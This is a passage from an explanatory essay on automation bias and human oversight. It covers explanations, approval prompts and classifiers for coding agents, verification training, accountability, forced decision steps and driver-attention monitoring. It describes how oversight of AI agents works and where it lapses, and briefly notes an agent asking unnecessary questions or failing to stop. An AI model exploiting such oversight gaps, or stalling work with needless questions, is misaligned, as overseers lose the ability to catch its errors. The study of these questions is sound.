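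Explanations replaced some of this reading. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty and 57% of those who saw an explanation of its verdict. But people who saw explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Most still read some of the evidence and could compare it with the explanation, and several said they had spotted errors in the system's reasoning that way. A persuasive explanation may therefore do less harm when the evidence is shown alongside it.

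Even so, people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts with the evidence one click away. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the documents partly by appearance, treating statistics as a sign of credibility. Participants who trusted the system more made less use of the evidence in their decisions (r = −.29), so the people who most needed the documents may have been the least likely to rely on them.

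These results suggest that some signals make an answer easier to check, while others only make it look better supported. A user can compare a quotation from the relevant page with the answer in a few seconds. A long explanation may take more effort to check than the answer itself, but it looks like the product of careful work. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues fits this distinction, since explanations helped when they made advice easier to check.

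Like long explanations, helpful-looking diagrams can lead people to over-trust wrong answers. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, cite a study in which this happened even to experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items. They built a tool that lets food scientists trace an answer back to sentences in published papers. Their six participants used it to find several kinds of discrepancy, but could not detect a missing fact if the system had not retrieved it and they did not already know it.

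A signal is also more useful if it provides independent evidence. A model's explanation and stated confidence can share the errors in its answer because the same model produces all three. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had a similar weakness, since it compared two estimates that shared a source. A contradiction between an answer and its explanation is worth investigating, but agreement between them is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. A linked page is better evidence if someone else wrote it and the user reads it.

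### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and a mistake can delete files or send private data to the wrong place. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The approval prompt stops the work until the user responds, so users can't overlook it as they might a disclaimer. But it appears before harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, and a busy user may see hundreds in a day.

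Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would do the same if 97% of the actions were safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not simply agree to everything. Plans appear less often than these prompts and describe the work at a level where people have opinions, though users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have found a danger.

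In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among those who saw the request early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this loss of attention as "approval fatigue".

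The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so the checking rule predicts that they would look less carefully than a programmer protecting real data. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, in which an automatic classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked by just over half a percentage point.

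A quarter of interactive sessions already began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. These requests follow signs of trouble, so they are more informative than a prompt before every command, but the user must still notice any dangerous action the classifier lets through.

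Experienced users rely on automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the period before the classifier became the default, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

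Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that does not stop for approval also gives users more opportunity to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up earlier. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not include the number of errors users missed.

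The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions vary with the difficulty of the work, whereas permission prompts also appear before routine commands. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. A user who sees no question therefore cannot tell whether the work is going well or the agent has missed a problem.

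## What training, accountability and forced steps achieve

Warnings, scores and approval prompts change what a system shows. Organisations also try to change the person or the procedure. They tell operators to verify, add a second operator, hold people responsible for mistakes, or make them think about a problem before they see the computer's answer. Any of these may only make people check everything more, and most of the extra effort then goes into checking outputs that were right. Getting people to check the outputs that are wrong is more useful, but they need some reason to single those outputs out.

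### Telling people to verify

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested several of these measures at once. The 144 students used the same flight simulation as in her earlier experiment. According to her report to NASA, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The gauges were always right, but the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The experimenters told one group of students only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. They told a second group that they must check every instruction. They told a third group the same, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

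| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt significantly reduced commission errors. Students who also learned about these errors made about a third fewer of them than students who had learned only that they could verify. Skitka reports that they also did significantly better than the "must verify" group. That is doubtful, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only about 32 crews, so a difference of 0.72 could easily be chance.

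The prompt probably failed because it appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, which is also why many general disclaimers fail. A reminder to verify did help in Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school logic questions, but those participants had no other task. Skitka's students were also trying to keep a marker on a moving target, so even a glance at a gauge took attention away from it.

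None of the training reduced omission errors, although the experimenters had told the third group to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. A wrong instruction from the aid can remind students of the lesson, but they get no such cue when the aid misses an event. The experiment took place in a single session soon after the training, so it cannot show whether explaining the errors would still help an operator months later.

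### Adding a second person

Two people ought to miss less than one. The students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31%, and their lapses were independent, the share that both missed would be:

missed by both = 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10%

A pair would then miss about 0.6 of the six events. In fact, pairs made as many omission errors and as many commission errors as students working alone.

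Skitka had seen arguments that working with another person could improve or worsen performance. People often do better at a task they know well when others are present, which psychologists call social facilitation. They may also try less hard when they share the work, as in the experiments on clapping and watching for flashes. The two effects could have cancelled each other out. The co-pilots were also busy with 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. An extra person with no other work might have helped more, but would have added another salary.

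In a 2001 study of 48 professional pilots, Kathleen Mosier's group likewise found no benefit from instructions to verify or from a second crew member. Skitka mentions a companion study that had no pilots working alone for comparison, and this may be it. If so, it shows that a second pilot does not eliminate the errors, but it is weak evidence that a second pilot makes no difference.

### Making people answer for their decisions

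Operators often do not bear the loss when an error gets through. Holding them accountable makes them bear more of it, so by the checking rule they should check more.

In their early experiment with the false engine-fire message, Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Airline pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so the experiment may have added little to their sense of accountability. A later analysis of the data found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

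Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a clearer result in 2000 with 181 participants who were not professional pilots. Participants who had to account for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors, but those who had to account for their speed did not improve. Both groups knew they would have to account for themselves, so a general sense of being watched does not seem to be enough.

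But a simpler explanation is that participants who had to answer for accuracy also learned that the experimenters wanted it, which may have helped them decide where to put their effort among several competing tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one group the goal of accuracy without making anyone answer for it. If that group improved as much as the accountable one, an employer could get the benefit by setting priorities, without the threat of blame.

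*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, helped by an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This is consistent with accountable students checking the aid enough to catch its additional mistakes. However, the four groups had only about 13 students each, too few to show that the difference was absent rather than too small to detect.

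Accountability gives people more reason to check every output, including the correct ones, so it mainly increases checking in general. People can direct the extra effort well if they have gauges to consult, as the students did. A physician treating sepsis who has no independent evidence against the AI system's advice can only worry more or reject more of the advice. An employer who rewards speed while blaming people for errors encourages the behaviour seen in the group that did not improve.

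### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Another approach is to remove the automation temporarily. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, over three 30-minute sessions with the automated engine monitor and the two competing tasks from the 1993 experiments.

Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The control groups' task stayed automated throughout. All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation was running again, both groups with a period of manual control caught significantly more failures than before.

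This is a better result than an hour of ordinary practice produced in Singh and colleagues' work. The timing may matter, because the interruption came after people had settled into ignoring the gauges. While they did the task by hand, they had to scan the gauges, and some of that habit may have lasted once the automation took over. The change itself may also have made them wonder whether the automation was working properly. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also could not show how often an operator would need another handover, because only about 40 minutes remained after the first.

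Giving the task back to operators adds ten minutes of work, at a time when they may be busy. Giving it back only to people who monitor badly reduces the added work, but requires a way to identify them. In the simulation, the experimenters had planted the failures and could count how many each person caught. Real equipment fails too rarely to score people this way, and nobody knows about the failures that everyone missed. Operators could instead receive planted faults, as participants did during training in the life-support experiments.

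Giving people back control of a task, like holding them accountable for it, makes them look at the whole task more often, but it does not show them which of the automation's decisions are wrong. That matters less for a gauge than for a diagnosis, because anyone who looks at a gauge in its red zone can see the fault.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers who study AI assistants have mostly tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a person at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

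The standard experiment is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates, an error participants had a chance of noticing if they looked at the photograph.

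Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One version also stated how confident the AI was when it was unsure. Others faced one of three forced steps: they made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the first two.

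| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced a forced step. The steps reduced over-reliance, but people would still have done much better on those meals with no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, though with fewer than 200 people spread over all the designs, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

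Over all the meals, however, the forced steps brought no significant improvement. The calculated row suggests why. People seem to have lost about five percentage points when the AI was right, and gained 19 when it was wrong. If w is the share of meals on which the AI is wrong, then:

change in accuracy = w × 19 − (1 − w) × 5 points

At the experiment's 25% error rate, this gives a gain of one point. The gain disappears once the AI is wrong on fewer than about 21% of meals, and at a 5% error rate the forced steps would lower accuracy by almost four points. The researchers did not test whether the five-point loss was statistically significant, and it is small enough to be chance. If the loss is real, forced steps help people when the AI is often wrong but lower their accuracy when it is more reliable. The steps could still be worth having where following a wrong answer does much more harm than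 rejecting a right one.

The forced steps nevertheless seem to have made people more selective as well as more cautious, since the fall in wrong suggestions followed was about three times the apparent loss on right ones. Someone who has already chosen the rice and then sees the AI recommend removing the beans has a reason to look at the plate again, and has less reason to if the two agree. The person's own first answer is in effect an indicator that is fairly independent of the AI. This depends on the person being able to do the task, because a first guess made with no knowledge of the subject would disagree with right and wrong answers almost equally often.

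### Who benefits, and who objects

Participants found the designs with forced steps more complex than the ones that showed the suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that asked its customers which design they preferred would therefore be likely to pick one with which they missed more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. They concluded that the forced steps mainly helped those who enjoy it, and worried that such designs would widen the gap between the two groups. Their figures don't clearly support this conclusion. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the others. The groups differed more on a stricter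 measure that also required the best replacement, where the share rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. So few answers were fully correct, however, that this comparison is uncertain.

Later work has found the same weakness in higher-stakes decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forced steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Judging the risk of violence is much harder than spotting the rice on a plate, so participants may not have been confident enough in a first answer of their own to weigh it against the AI's.

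Withholding part of the answer has also had mixed results. In another study that *AI Watchdog* describes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of a worked solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. A complete solution lets a person follow every step and find the faulty one. Friction is useful if it leads people to check the answer, but leaving out a step can prevent them from checking. Most of this research concerns single decisions, whereas a user may talk to an assistant for an hour. Few people would tolerate a 30-second wait before every reply.

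### Asking questions about an AI's plan

Many assistants now present a plan before they carry out a long task. The user can then spot a misunderstanding early, but a plausible plan is as easy to approve without checking as a plausible answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help.

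Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the plan carried over to the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, answered any questions, then rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI.

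One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps from options that included a false one. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Answering both sets was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason to be wary of asking users which safeguard works.

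People who answered the questions about assumptions were significantly more likely to change their rating than people who answered none, though the effect was small. A changed rating does not show that they had found the error. Across all groups, people changed their ratings somewhat more often on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, but the difference was not significant, so the questions may have made people reconsider their ratings whether or not the plan was flawed.

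Dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned participants to the groups in rotation, but only 45 people finished the experiment in the group asked about assumptions, compared with 60 in the group asked no questions. If impatient people gave up, those who stayed would have been more careful to begin with. The burden of the questions cannot fully explain the difference in completion, since 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both sets.

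OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions, one step at a time, which limits what the questions can reveal. A question about a step may expose a problem with that step, but it does not directly address a missing one. If the model misunderstood the request when it wrote the plan, it could also make the same mistake when it listed the assumptions. Users who first wrote down the steps they expected would have something more independent to compare the plan with, though this would take them longer.

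### Drivers who have to prove they are watching

Partially automated cars impose a forced step on millions of drivers. The car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver must also show signs of attention throughout the journey, or the car issues stronger warnings and may eventually switch the automation off. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses accidents involving Tesla's version, Autopilot, as one of its three case studies of over-reliance.

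Some cars monitor attention by measuring steering torque, the small twisting force that a driver's hands put on the wheel. This is a poor measure because a driver can tug at the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver with a light grip may still get a warning. Other cars use a camera to follow the driver's head or eyes. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not whether a driver facing the road has noticed the stopped lorry ahead. Similarly, eye tracking could not show whether pilots had understood a mode.

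The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was thought to have been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less severely. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver through a software update. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

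A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, shows how drivers can satisfy such a system without paying attention. Fourteen people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to the first reminder, so the warnings escalated less often over time. But they also learned how long they had between reminders, and used the time for other things.

Driver-assistance systems remind drivers to pay attention based on what their hands or eyes are doing, whether or not the car is about to make a mistake. A driver who responds to every reminder can still be looking away when the car fails to detect a parked fire engine. A warning about the hazard itself would be more useful, but the car can give one only if it has detected the hazard.
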